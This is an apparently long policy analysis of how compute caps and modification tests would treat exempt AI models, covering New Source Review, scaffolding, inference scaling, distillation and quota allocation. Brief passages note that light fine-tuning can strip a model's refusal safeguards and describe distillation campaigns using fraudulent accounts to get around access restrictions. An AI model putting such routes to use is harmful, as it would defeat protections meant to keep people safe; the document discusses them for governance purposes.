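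ControlAI's application licence uses a test of this kind, since approval is automatic unless capability rises significantly. The proposal doesn't define "significant", so a regulator would have to decide which tests to use and how large an improvement counts.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025), an external study for the European Commission, describes how a test for whether a modified model counts as new might work. Evaluators would score the original and modified models in four cognitive domains and add up the sizes of the differences, whether gains or losses. The modified model would count as new if the total exceeded a threshold, which the study leaves to policymakers to set.

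Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider comparing the two models' answers question by question, which can detect narrower changes. They prefer broad scores for general-purpose models because regulators would otherwise have to test a huge number of tasks. But broad scores might hardly change if a model became much better at designing pathogens and at nothing else, which is a serious drawback for a licensing regime. They acknowledge that a model's inclinations can also change while its abilities stay the same. A little fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and neither a compute limit nor a test of broad abilities would necessarily detect this.

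A test of intended use suits narrower products, such as the EU's high-risk AI systems. These systems lose their exemption when their design changes significantly. Recital 177 of the AI Act equates such a change with a "substantial modification", which includes a change of intended purpose. If a company took an exempt system for ranking job applicants and sold it to schools for grading pupils, the exemption would presumably end even though the software was the same. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that repurposing can also turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one, and that this is harder to judge for general-purpose AI. A chatbot that already answers questions about medicine, law and programming, for example, has no single intended purpose.

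### Three changes of 30 percent

The compute limits differ widely for the same model. The table applies them to a hypothetical model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A company then trains the model further three times, each time with 30 percent of the original compute, or 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Rule | Limit for this model | One change | All three (4.5 × 10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, another company | About 1.7 × 10^25 | Within the limit | Over the limit if the changes add up, which the guidelines leave open |
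| EU, original developer | None | Same model | Same model |
| SB 1047 | 3 × 10^25, and more than $10 million | Within the limit | Over the limit if the changes add up, on which the definition is silent |
| 15 percent proposal | 7.5 × 10^24 | Over the limit | Over the limit, and the proposal expressly adds changes up |
| MIRI's draft | 10^23 per run | Banned | Banned |
| ControlAI | No figure | Depends on tests | Depends on which version the tests use for comparison |

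SB 1047's limit is in the table only for comparison. The bill's fine-tuning test applied to models already trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would not have covered this model.

Whether repeated changes are added together matters more than the exact percentage. If the European limit applies to each change separately, a company could almost double a model's training compute through several changes without becoming a provider. Orrick still advises companies that modify models to keep a running total, because the guidelines emphasise a model's whole life cycle and the Act counts training compute cumulatively.

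The guidelines also don't specify which version is the "original" after several companies have modified a model in turn. If each company may count from the version it received, three successive increases of 30 percent would raise the model's total training compute from 5 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, though no company would have added as much as a third of the compute behind the version it received.

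The proposal by Pistillo and Villalobos avoids this if the regulator adds up all changes since the cut-off date. The third of three 6 percent changes would then put the model over the limit. MIRI's limit is so low that splitting gains little. A developer would need 150 runs of 10^23 FLOP to match one of the changes in the table, and inspectors would have to approve each run.

A capability test could handle repeated changes by always comparing the latest version with the one from the cut-off date. The regulator would need a stored copy of that earlier version, or at least its full test results. Pacchiardi and colleagues chose a measure that adds up exactly when successive changes affect different abilities or push the same ability in the same direction.

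### New Source Review

American air-pollution law has had an exemption of this kind since the 1970s. The Clean Air Act of 1970 provided for emission standards for new factories and power plants, and in 1977 Congress added a permit procedure called New Source Review. Anyone who built a large coal plant had to install modern pollution controls. Existing plants didn't need them until their owners made a modification, which the Act defines as a physical or operational change that increases emissions. Congress expected owners to close or modernise the old plants eventually, and in 1979 a federal appeals court said the exemption was not meant to be a "perpetual immunity".

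The EPA excluded routine maintenance, repair and replacement from the definition of a modification but didn't define "routine". In the 1980s the Wisconsin Electric Power Company planned to replace major components, including steam drums, at a coal plant whose units dated from 1935 to 1950. The EPA decided this wasn't routine. A federal appeals court agreed in 1990, after considering the work's nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost. Companies could then judge their own projects by the same factors but couldn't be sure the EPA would agree.

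In November 1999 the federal government sued seven electricity companies, claiming that they had rebuilt old plants over many years and called it maintenance. The companies replied that such work was normal in the industry and that the EPA had long known about it. One of them, American Electric Power, settled in 2007 and agreed to install pollution controls worth an estimated $4.6 billion.

The EPA tried to end the argument in 2003 with a numerical rule. Replacing equipment would count as routine if it cost no more than 20 percent of the value of the whole unit and met some other conditions. An appeals court struck the rule down in 2006 because the Act covers "any physical change" that increases emissions. In 2007 the Supreme Court, in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy*, allowed the EPA to measure a plant's emissions per year instead of per hour. This mattered because a refurbished plant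 often pollutes no more per hour but can run for more hours.

Regulators also had to deal with owners who split large renovations into smaller projects. The EPA adds projects together if they are substantially related. Since 2018 it has presumed that projects three or more years apart are not substantially related, so an owner who is willing to wait can still split up a renovation.

Economists have long argued that such exemptions keep old plants open, because an owner who would need expensive controls on a new plant has a reason to keep repairing the old one. Robert Stavins, in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006), argued that stricter rules for new plants slow the replacement of old ones, make it more expensive to reduce pollution and can even increase pollution for a time. Jonathan Nash and Richard Revesz, in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (2007), criticised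 the relaxation of the modification test, which would let owners renew old plants without losing the exemption. They accepted that existing plants might need some transitional relief, but only for a limited time.

The measured effects are less uniform than the theory:

- Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) studied 44 electricity companies from 1969 to 1983. They estimated that stricter rules for new plants had made the companies' equipment about three years older on average, but found no statistically significant effect on emissions.
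- List, Millimet and McHone (2004) found that New Source Review reduced modifications at factories in New York State, with little effect on closures.
- Bushnell and Wolfram (2012) looked at coal plants when enforcement became stricter. They found some evidence that the plants most at risk of losing their exemption cut capital spending, but no clear effect on emissions.
- Bialek, Gregory and Revesz later found that exempt coal boilers ran more and stayed open longer than they would have under the rules for new ones.

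Together these studies support the claim that owners kept exempt plants longer and avoided modifying them, but they are weaker evidence that total pollution rose as a result. From 1995 a national cap on sulphur dioxide also covered old plants, starting with the dirtiest, so an owner who kept one open had to pay for its emissions.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

AI developers would have the same reasons as plant owners to stay just below the threshold for losing their exemption, split large changes into small ones and describe improvements as maintenance. A developer could call a large round of reinforcement learning a bug fix, and a regulator who disagreed might have to reconstruct, years later, what the training was for. The EPA could measure a plant's emissions, but nobody has a comparable measure of the danger from a model.

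Electricity from an old plant is as useful to customers as electricity from a new one, but an old AI model loses customers as soon as competitors offer something better. Developers therefore replace their models quickly, even when the law would let them keep the old ones. But this pressure depends on new models being legal. Under a cap like MIRI's, nobody could train a much larger successor, and exempt models might remain the best available for as long as the cap lasted. Developers would then have a very strong incentive to preserve and extend them.

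Old coal plants also wear out, and their owners eventually have to modify or close them. But under a modification test alone, a developer could keep a model's exemption forever by leaving its weights unchanged. This may do less harm than keeping old coal plants, which were generally dirtier than new ones. Old models are generally less capable than new ones, and a cap on training is mainly a response to what more capable models might do.

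### Safety fixes

A strict test can discourage developers from making an exempt model safer. Suppose a company discovers that users can trick its model into explaining how to make a weapon. It could train the model to refuse such requests, but if that ended the exemption, the company might leave the fault alone or rely on a filter outside the model. In 2002, the EPA concluded that New Source Review had similarly led companies to cancel projects that would have improved the reliability, efficiency and safety of existing plants. The agency was preparing to relax the rules at the time, so its conclusion calls for some caution, but it is consistent with the fall in spending that Bushnell and Wolfram found.

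The risk depends on how strict the limit is. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. For a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, 1 percent is 5 × 10^23 FLOP and 0.01 percent is 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Under MIRI's draft, a fix using the smaller amount would need no permission. A fix using the larger amount would be five times the limit, so the developer would need an exception from the agreement's technical body. Both amounts are far below the European limit and the 15 percent proposal.

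A capability test can penalise safety work even when that work uses almost no compute. Pacchiardi and colleagues list unlearning among the changes that alter a model's behaviour, and their measure counts lost abilities the same way as gained ones. Removing a model's knowledge of biological weapons could therefore make it count as a new model.

Drafters could exempt any training done for safety, but the same training can also make a model more capable. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions makes it easier to control but also brings out abilities it already had. Developers would also have an incentive to label their work as safety research. Drafters could avoid arguments about motive by allowing a small amount of further training for any purpose, such as a total of 1 percent of the original compute since the cut-off date. But that can be enough to greatly improve some skills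 or to remove a model's safeguards.

Regulators could also approve changes in advance. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that keeps learning after its release doesn't count as substantially modified if the provider planned and assessed the changes beforehand. The FDA has had a similar power for medical devices since 2022. Advance approval suits predictable updates better than repairs to unforeseen faults. Pacchiardi and colleagues also know of no technique that can reliably bound in advance how fine-tuning will change a model, and they doubt that one will appear soon.

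A test like ControlAI's, which counts only increases in capability, is probably the best fit for safety fixes. Removing dangerous knowledge would pass easily. The developer would still have to test the new version, and people could exploit the fault in the meantime. A regulator could let the developer install an urgent fix first and test it afterwards, then order a return to the old version if a dangerous ability had increased. This would work for a model on the developer's own servers, but not for one with published weights, because nobody can take back an update once it is published.

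The incentive to avoid repairs also depends on how much the developer would lose if the exemption ended. In Europe, the extra time that makers of older general-purpose models have to comply runs out in August 2027, so after that they will have no exemption to lose. An exempt hiring system has no such deadline, so its provider will still have a reason to leave a flawed design alone in 2037.

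## How exempt models gain capability without a large new training run

Tests for modification are based mainly on the changes a developer makes to a model's weights. But a model can become more capable with the same weights if its users give it better tools or let it work for longer. A small amount of further training can add more capability, and a developer can use an old model to train a new one.

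| Route | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | The software around the model, such as its tools, its memory and the loop in which it acts and checks its work | The weights |
| More inference | The amount of text the model may read and write before it finishes | The weights, and often the software |
| Light post-training | The weights, usually for a small fraction of the original compute | The result of the original pretraining |
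| Distillation | A new model learns from the old one's outputs | The old model |

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers can compare such improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. If giving a model a web browser raises its test score as much as training it with five times the compute would, the browser's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

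Davidson, Denain and colleagues made the early estimates in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), using results from other papers rather than new experiments. Most of the techniques they studied improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
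|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| An agent that plans, tries and reflects on its mistakes | More than 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
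| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science, more than 67 on maths | 10% | Unchanged |

A gain of 20 on one test doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the compute. Most of these techniques help with particular kinds of task, while more training compute tends to help with nearly all of them. The researchers behind the papers may also have chosen tests that made their methods look good. One estimate, for a combination of techniques on a maths test, was 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues concede that some of their figures look implausibly high.

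The figures also describe models from 2023 and earlier. Today's leading models reason step by step and use tools, so a model exempted now already has much of this improvement.

### Better software around the same weights

Newer experiments keep the model fixed and change only the scaffold. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on 139 assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. He ran each model with three scaffolds: a simple loop of thinking and acting, a team of three roles (planner, actor and checker), and a program that writes a complete plan before acting.

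On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault. The gap was 14 points when Starace counted those runs as failures. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 4 to 6 points. Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models, but the results contradicted this. The simple loop also had different tools, so some of the gap may come from the tools rather than how the work was organised. A regulator might not care about this distinction, since neither the tools nor the organisation changes the model's weights.

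In *ReCreate* (2026), five open-source scaffolds all used GPT-4o to repair 300 software faults. The best scaffold fixed 147, and the five together fixed 184, a quarter more. This is probably the most anyone could gain by combining them, because the total counts a fault as fixed if any of the five attempts worked, and in practice somebody would have to recognise which one did.

A scaffold can also work with more than one model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the software around coding models, cites an experiment in which new tools raised performance by 3.3 percentage points and long-term memory raised it by 5.6, while a new system prompt (the model's standing instructions) lowered it by 2.3. The improved scaffold also worked with models from four families. One programmer who publishes a better scaffold could therefore improve many exempt models.

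### More inference

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues varied the number of tokens a model could use on each task while keeping the models and scaffold fixed. Most of the team work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government. The table shows the average gain when they raised the token budget above the level that published tests typically use.

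| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
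| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on FrontierMath varied widely between models, and the test had only 12 problems. The software tests show little gain partly because their usual token budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these tests by about 25 percent. In half of the runs, the model was also told whether each answer was right before it tried again. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it, and people who use a model on a real problem often can't provide it.

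Larger token budgets have some of their largest effects in cybersecurity. AISI measures a model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon on short hacking challenges from about 2 hours to 14. In simulated attacks on whole networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent.

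Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a longer task takes more tokens anyway, just as it takes a person more hours, and this accounts for part of the rise. A model with a small budget may run out of tokens before it finishes. A bigger budget then reveals an ability the model already had, but users can still get that ability by paying for more tokens.

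Large token budgets are affordable. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

#### How much training compute inference can replace

Pistillo and Villalobos also estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute lets a developer reach the same performance with about a hundredth of the training compute. Adding more inference compute beyond that usually doesn't improve performance. Maths and coding are exceptions, where 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

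The best recent check is *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a project for MIRI's fellowship programme that compares public test results for models of different sizes. To score 70 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14.

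Both figures fit the older estimate. If the relationship holds over two tenfold steps, replacing 100 times the training compute takes about 200 times as many tokens at the lower rate and 630 times as many at the higher one. Each token takes less compute in a smaller model, so inference compute would increase by less than the number of tokens. However, the training compute of most closed models is an estimate, and the comparison covers few tests.

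For a model at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, the estimate implies performance like that of a 10^26 FLOP model from the same period, at least on suitable tasks. That is close to the size of Claude Opus 4. The cost per answer follows from three rules of thumb. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data, an efficiently trained model sees about 20 tokens per parameter, and producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP therefore has about 90 billion parameters and needs roughly 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. (Pistillo and Villalobos give 10^11 FLOP for a whole request, but that is closer to the cost of one token.)

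The next table assumes that an ordinary answer is 1,000 tokens long and that an H100 runs at a tenth of its peak speed, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train models. It spreads MIRI's price of $31,000 per chip over five years and leaves out electricity, buildings and profit.

| | FLOP | Time on one H100 | Chip cost per answer | Chip cost of a million answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
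| Ordinary answer | 2 × 10^14 | 2 seconds | 0.04 cents | $400 |
| 100 times the inference | 2 × 10^16 | 3 minutes | 4 cents | $40,000 |
| 1,000 times the inference | 2 × 10^17 | 33 minutes | 39 cents | $400,000 |

The extra inference would be a noticeable burden for a company serving millions of people, but not for someone with one hard problem. It would therefore be more useful to a small group with a specific aim, such as breaking into a particular network, than to a company running a mass-market chatbot.

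Extra inference compute can only partly make up for less training compute. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget. OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b together, but used nine times as much compute to train the larger one. The larger model scored higher at every budget, and on a scientific coding test each additional token helped it five times as much as it helped the smaller model. Extra inference seems to replace training least well on the hardest tasks.

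### A small amount of further training

Some fine-tuning takes little enough compute to fit within MIRI's limits on further training. Davidson and colleagues estimate that teaching a model to use tools took 0.1 percent of its training compute. For DeepSeek-R1, that share would be 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which needs no permission. For Claude Opus 4, it would be 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is over the limit. The estimate comes from a small model and probably overstates the share for large ones, because the compute needed to fine-tune on a given dataset grows more slowly with model size than pretraining compute does.

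Reasoning models show how much a model can gain from further training. They learn, largely through reinforcement learning, to produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Ruiloba Portilla cites a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 from this on maths and science tests. DeepSeek has reported that turning its V3 model into the reasoning model R1 cost $294,000 in chip time, about 5 percent of the cost of training V3. If compute scaled with cost, that would be 5 percent of V3's 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2 × 10^23, twice what MIRI's draft allows in one run. The true figure is probably lower, because chips spend much of reinforcement learning generating text, which uses less of their computing capacity. A developer might therefore exceed the limit only slightly, or might stay within it.

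To prevent another jump of this size, drafters would also need to review which training techniques inspectors may approve, because a better technique yields more capability from the same 10^23 FLOP.

### Whether the gains level off

With one scaffold and one attempt per task, the gains from more inference shrink and often stop. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by half-year of release and found diminishing returns in every group. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a note from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that quadrupling Claude Opus 4.5's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon on software tasks.

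Where the curve flattens depends on the task. All six models that McFadyen and colleagues tried on HealthBench levelled off within the usual budget. On TerminalBench, all six were still improving at 10 million tokens, and on AISI's short hacking challenges, all ten were still improving at 50 million. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

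A curve can also flatten because of the set-up. joelbkr notes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that a single long attempt typically stops improving, but a simple scaffold can run many short attempts and keep the best. This works on tasks where the model can see its score. Ruiloba Portilla's analysis doesn't cover repeated attempts, so it may underestimate the ceiling for such tasks.

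The most direct evidence on an ageing model comes from *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent software. On a set of software faults, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved 33.6 percent with one scaffold and 53.6 percent with the best. Claude Opus 4, from 2025, solved 73.2 percent with a scaffold on which the older model solved 49 percent. Changing the scaffold raised the older model's score by 20 points, but its best score was still almost 20 points below the newer model's.

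So a frozen model's capability probably does have a limit, set largely by its original training, but its first test results can be well below that limit. According to AISI, newer models gain more from large token budgets than older ones do, so the models with the most room to improve after a cut-off would be the last ones developers finished before it. A better experiment would test a 2024 model every year with the best scaffold available at the time, but nobody seems to have published one.

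### Teaching a new model with an old one

An exempt model can also raise the capability of new models that stay below the cap. In distillation, a developer trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

Some developers also train their models on the outputs of other companies' models, according to disclosures in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. According to Just Security, OpenAI told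 a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

In September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. They said distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and made development much faster and cheaper.

None of this shows how much ability the student models gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. Anthropic also has a commercial interest and uses the distillation campaigns to argue for export controls. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro comes close to the best closed models, but Moonshot also has skilled researchers and many chips.

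Older experiments give a rough estimate of the effect. Davidson and colleagues estimate a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 for Orca, a small model that learned from detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. Pistillo and Villalobos also assume savings of up to a factor of 10, but they infer this partly from how much smaller the student models were. In the direct comparison they show, the best students needed 60 percent less compute, a factor of 2.5. A student trained with 10^24 FLOP might therefore perform like an ordinary model trained with 2.5 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP.

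Distillation transfers existing ability more easily than it adds new ability. Davidson and colleagues point out that it can't improve the largest models, because they have no better teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an exception called kickstarting, a reinforcement learning method in which the student may surpass its teacher. In the experiment they cite, a student with several specialist teachers eventually outperformed a model trained from scratch by 42 percent.

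A cap on compute hardly restricts the copying itself. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens. Training a 90-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, just below the threshold at which MIRI's draft starts to require approval. An exempt model that stays open to the public could serve as a teacher for as long as its operator runs it.

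#### Counting the teacher's compute

Aguirre proposes counting the teacher model's training compute towards the student's total. An appendix to Keep the Future Human derives this rule from a general principle that the compute behind an output includes every earlier computation that could have changed it, including those that produced the training data. If another model wrote some of that data, that model's training counts too. The count goes back only as far as the point where a person made a significant change to the material, and it excludes models that people tried and discarded.

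Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP counts a teacher model's training compute toward the student's total. If a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to train a student on the answers of a model like Grok 4, which was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the student's total is 5.01 × 10^26, about half the cap. Adding a second teacher trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP would put the total over the cap and make the student illegal. If MIRI's much lower cap used the same rule, nobody could legally distil an exempt model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, however small the student. European law does not count the teacher's training compute.

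An auditor would have trouble applying the rule for several reasons:

- **The data doesn't identify its author.** Text from a model looks much like text from a person, and a developer could remove anything that gave it away.
- **Intermediaries hide the buyer.** Anthropic found a reseller running more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, adds that companies can buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than direct attacks.
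- **The teacher's compute may be secret.** The student's developer can't report a number that the teacher's developer has never published.
- **Chatbot text is all over the internet.** A strict auditor would have to count the compute of every major chatbot towards any new model that learned from recent web pages. A lenient one would need a minimum share, and developers could stay just below it.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two simpler rules. A regulator could cover every student model whose teacher is above the threshold, or apply a threshold ten times lower to distilled models. Under the second rule, the auditor wouldn't need to know the teacher's compute, but would still have to establish that the model was distilled.

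### Better training methods

Developers also keep finding better algorithms and data that let them train a model of a given ability with less compute, which is often called algorithmic progress. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore expects AI to keep improving under a cap on training compute, even one below what developers commonly use today. Algorithmic progress helps new models under the cap. It doesn't change frozen weights, but exempt models can benefit from better post-training methods.

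Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how much compute it would take at the start of the agreement to match a later training run of 10^24 FLOP.

| Years after the cap begins | At 3 times a year | At 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| 4 | 8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^31 |

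The last figure is far beyond any existing model, so nobody knows whether such a trend could continue. Progress might also slow under a cap, because developers could no longer test ideas at full scale.

Exempt models would eventually lose their lead even at the lower rate. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as MIRI's cap allows. If training efficiency tripled each year, a new model under the cap would match Grok 4 in less than six years. If it rose 60-fold each year, that would take about a year and a half. In the first years after a cut-off, the strongest models would be exempt ones with better scaffolds and more inference. Later, the greater worry would be new models that comply with a cap set for older methods.

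### Possible responses

**Inference caps.** A regulator could limit the compute used to run a model. Aguirre's limits are too high to affect the cases above. At his maximum speed of 10^20 FLOP per second, an answer that used 1,000 times the normal inference compute would take about two milliseconds. Pistillo and Villalobos would instead convert heavy inference into its equivalent in training compute and add it to the model's total. In their example, a 10^24 FLOP model counts as 10^26 once its developer raises inference from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP per request. They describe this increase in inference as three orders of magnitude, but it is four.

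Such a rule could work for a company that logs its customers' requests, but it would not reach private users of open weights. MIRI's draft leaves up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and at the speed assumed earlier, these could process 50 million tokens with a model trained on 10^24 FLOP in under two hours. Pistillo and Villalobos admit that enforcement would be difficult for maths and coding, where the trade between training and inference compute extends furthest and a regulator would have to watch hundreds of smaller models.

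Lowering the training cap can offset progress in training methods, but not better ways of using frozen models. If training efficiency triples each year, the cap would have to fall from 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP in four years. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could do that much training in about nine days, so governments would have to lower the hardware limit too. Barnett warns that if progress continues unchecked, a single consumer graphics card might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, which would probably make limits on compute unworkable.

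**Capability triggers.** An authority could test exempt models and restrict any that reached a dangerous level. Only this response would detect gains from every route, but the result depends on how the authority runs the test. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million. The rules would therefore have to specify a token budget and a scaffold, and the authority would have to repeat the tests as budgets grow and scaffolds improve. Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, with protective measures starting below the capability level that evaluators consider dangerous.

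The computing costs of testing are modest. McFadyen and colleagues used 71 hacking challenges with five attempts at each, which would cost about $3,600 per model at AISI's average of $10 per attempt. It is harder to decide what to do when an open-weight model fails the test years after its release.

Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. They could keep track of leading researchers and interview them about their work, which is feasible because relatively few people can advance the frontier. The restrictions would be much less effective if researchers moved to uncooperative countries or if AI systems could do the research themselves.

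Restrictions on research suit pretraining methods better than scaffolding. A new pretraining method usually needs specialists and large experiments, whereas many ordinary programmers can write a scaffold, and a ban on improving scaffolds would cover much of the software industry. Raising a token budget isn't research. In AISI's simulated network attacks, the operator needed no particular technical skill to get better results by raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens.

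## Sharing out compute quotas by past use

Most published limits apply to a single training run, model or cluster. None of the thresholds in *How to Catch a GPU* limits the total compute of a company or country. Without a limit on total compute, a party may train as many permitted models as it can afford, and drafters have no quotas to share out. A regime that capped the world's total compute would have to decide how much each party may use. Dividing the total by past use would be another form of grandfathering, because it would carry the old distribution of computing power into the new regime, even though it wouldn't exempt any particular model or chip.

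### The formula and the alternatives

Under a past-use rule, a party's quota is the total cap multiplied by its share of all use in a baseline period:

quota = total cap × (party's baseline use ÷ everyone's baseline use)

Suppose parties A, B and C used 60, 30 and 10 units of compute in the baseline year, and the regime caps the total at 50. A gets 50 × 60/100 = 30 units, B gets 15 and C gets 5. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, write the same rule as past use multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 here. Drafters could also choose one of these rules:

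- Benchmarking rewards efficiency. The authority multiplies each party's output by a standard amount of compute per unit of output. Suppose A, B and C produced 60, 40 and 20 units of output. C is the most efficient, needing half a unit of compute for each. Applying C's rate to everyone gives quotas of 30, 20 and 10. These add up to 60, so the authority has to scale them down to 25, 16.7 and 8.3.
- In an auction, nobody gets a free quota, and the authority sells all 50 units to the highest bidders.
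- Equal shares per state give each party 16.7 units. Equal shares per person depend on population. If A and C have 100 million people each and B has 300 million, the quotas are 10, 30 and 10.
- With periodic updating, the authority starts from past use but recalculates the shares every few years from more recent use.

Now suppose the parties can trade permits at $1 billion per unit. At that price, A wants to use 25 units, B wants 15, C wants 5, and a newcomer, D, also wants 5. The table shows what A, B and C earn or pay.

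| Rule | Free quotas (A, B, C) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past use | 30, 15, 5 | Earns $5 billion | Neither | Neither |
| Benchmarking | 25, 16.7, 8.3 | Neither | Earns $1.7 billion | Earns $3.3 billion |
| Equal per state | 16.7 each | Pays $8.3 billion | Earns $1.7 billion | Earns $11.7 billion |
| Equal per person | 10, 30, 10 | Pays $15 billion | Earns $15 billion | Earns $5 billion |
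| Auction | None | Pays $25 billion | Pays $15 billion | Pays $5 billion |

A is $30 billion better off under the past-use rule than under an auction because it gets quota worth that much for free. D pays $5 billion under every rule in the table, to A under the past-use rule and to the authority in an auction. D would do better if the equal-share rule counted it as a fourth state, because it would then get 12.5 units and could sell 7.5. With updating, D pays for its first 5 units and gets a free quota of 5 once the authority recalculates.

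### What emissions trading showed

Governments have used these rules to divide permits for air pollution. The American acid rain programme, which Congress created in 1990, capped sulphur dioxide from power plants. The basic formula multiplied a plant's average fuel use in 1985–87 by a standard emission rate, so it combined past use with a benchmark. The EPA gave away about 97 percent of the permits and auctioned the rest, and owners of plants built later generally had to buy theirs. Power-plant emissions fell from about 16 million tons in 1990 to about 10 million in 2005. The cost was well below early predictions, partly because cheaper rail transport let plants switch to low-sulphur coal.

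The EU's carbon market, which opened in 2005, began less well. Governments had to give away at least 95 percent of permits in 2005–07 and at least 90 percent in 2008–12 (Knight 2012, *What is grandfathering?*). They set the early quotas from past emissions and industry forecasts, and handed out about 4 percent more permits than companies needed in 2005. When this surplus became public in spring 2006, the price fell within weeks from about €30 a tonne to less than half that. By the end of 2007 it was close to zero, because companies couldn't save these permits for later years.

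Electricity companies nevertheless profited, because permits can raise electricity prices even when companies get them free. Suppose a coal plant uses €30 of fuel and emits one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and a permit for one tonne sells for €20. The owner could sell the permit instead of using it, so the plant will run only if customers pay at least €50 per megawatt-hour. Since the permit was free, the extra €20 is profit. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006) estimated that German and Dutch generators passed on 60 to 100 percent of the permit price. A 2008 study by the consultancy Point Carbon for the environmental group WWF put the likely windfall in five countries at €23 billion to €71 billion for 2008–12. In much of the United States, regulators set electricity prices from companies' actual costs, which limited such windfalls in the acid rain programme.

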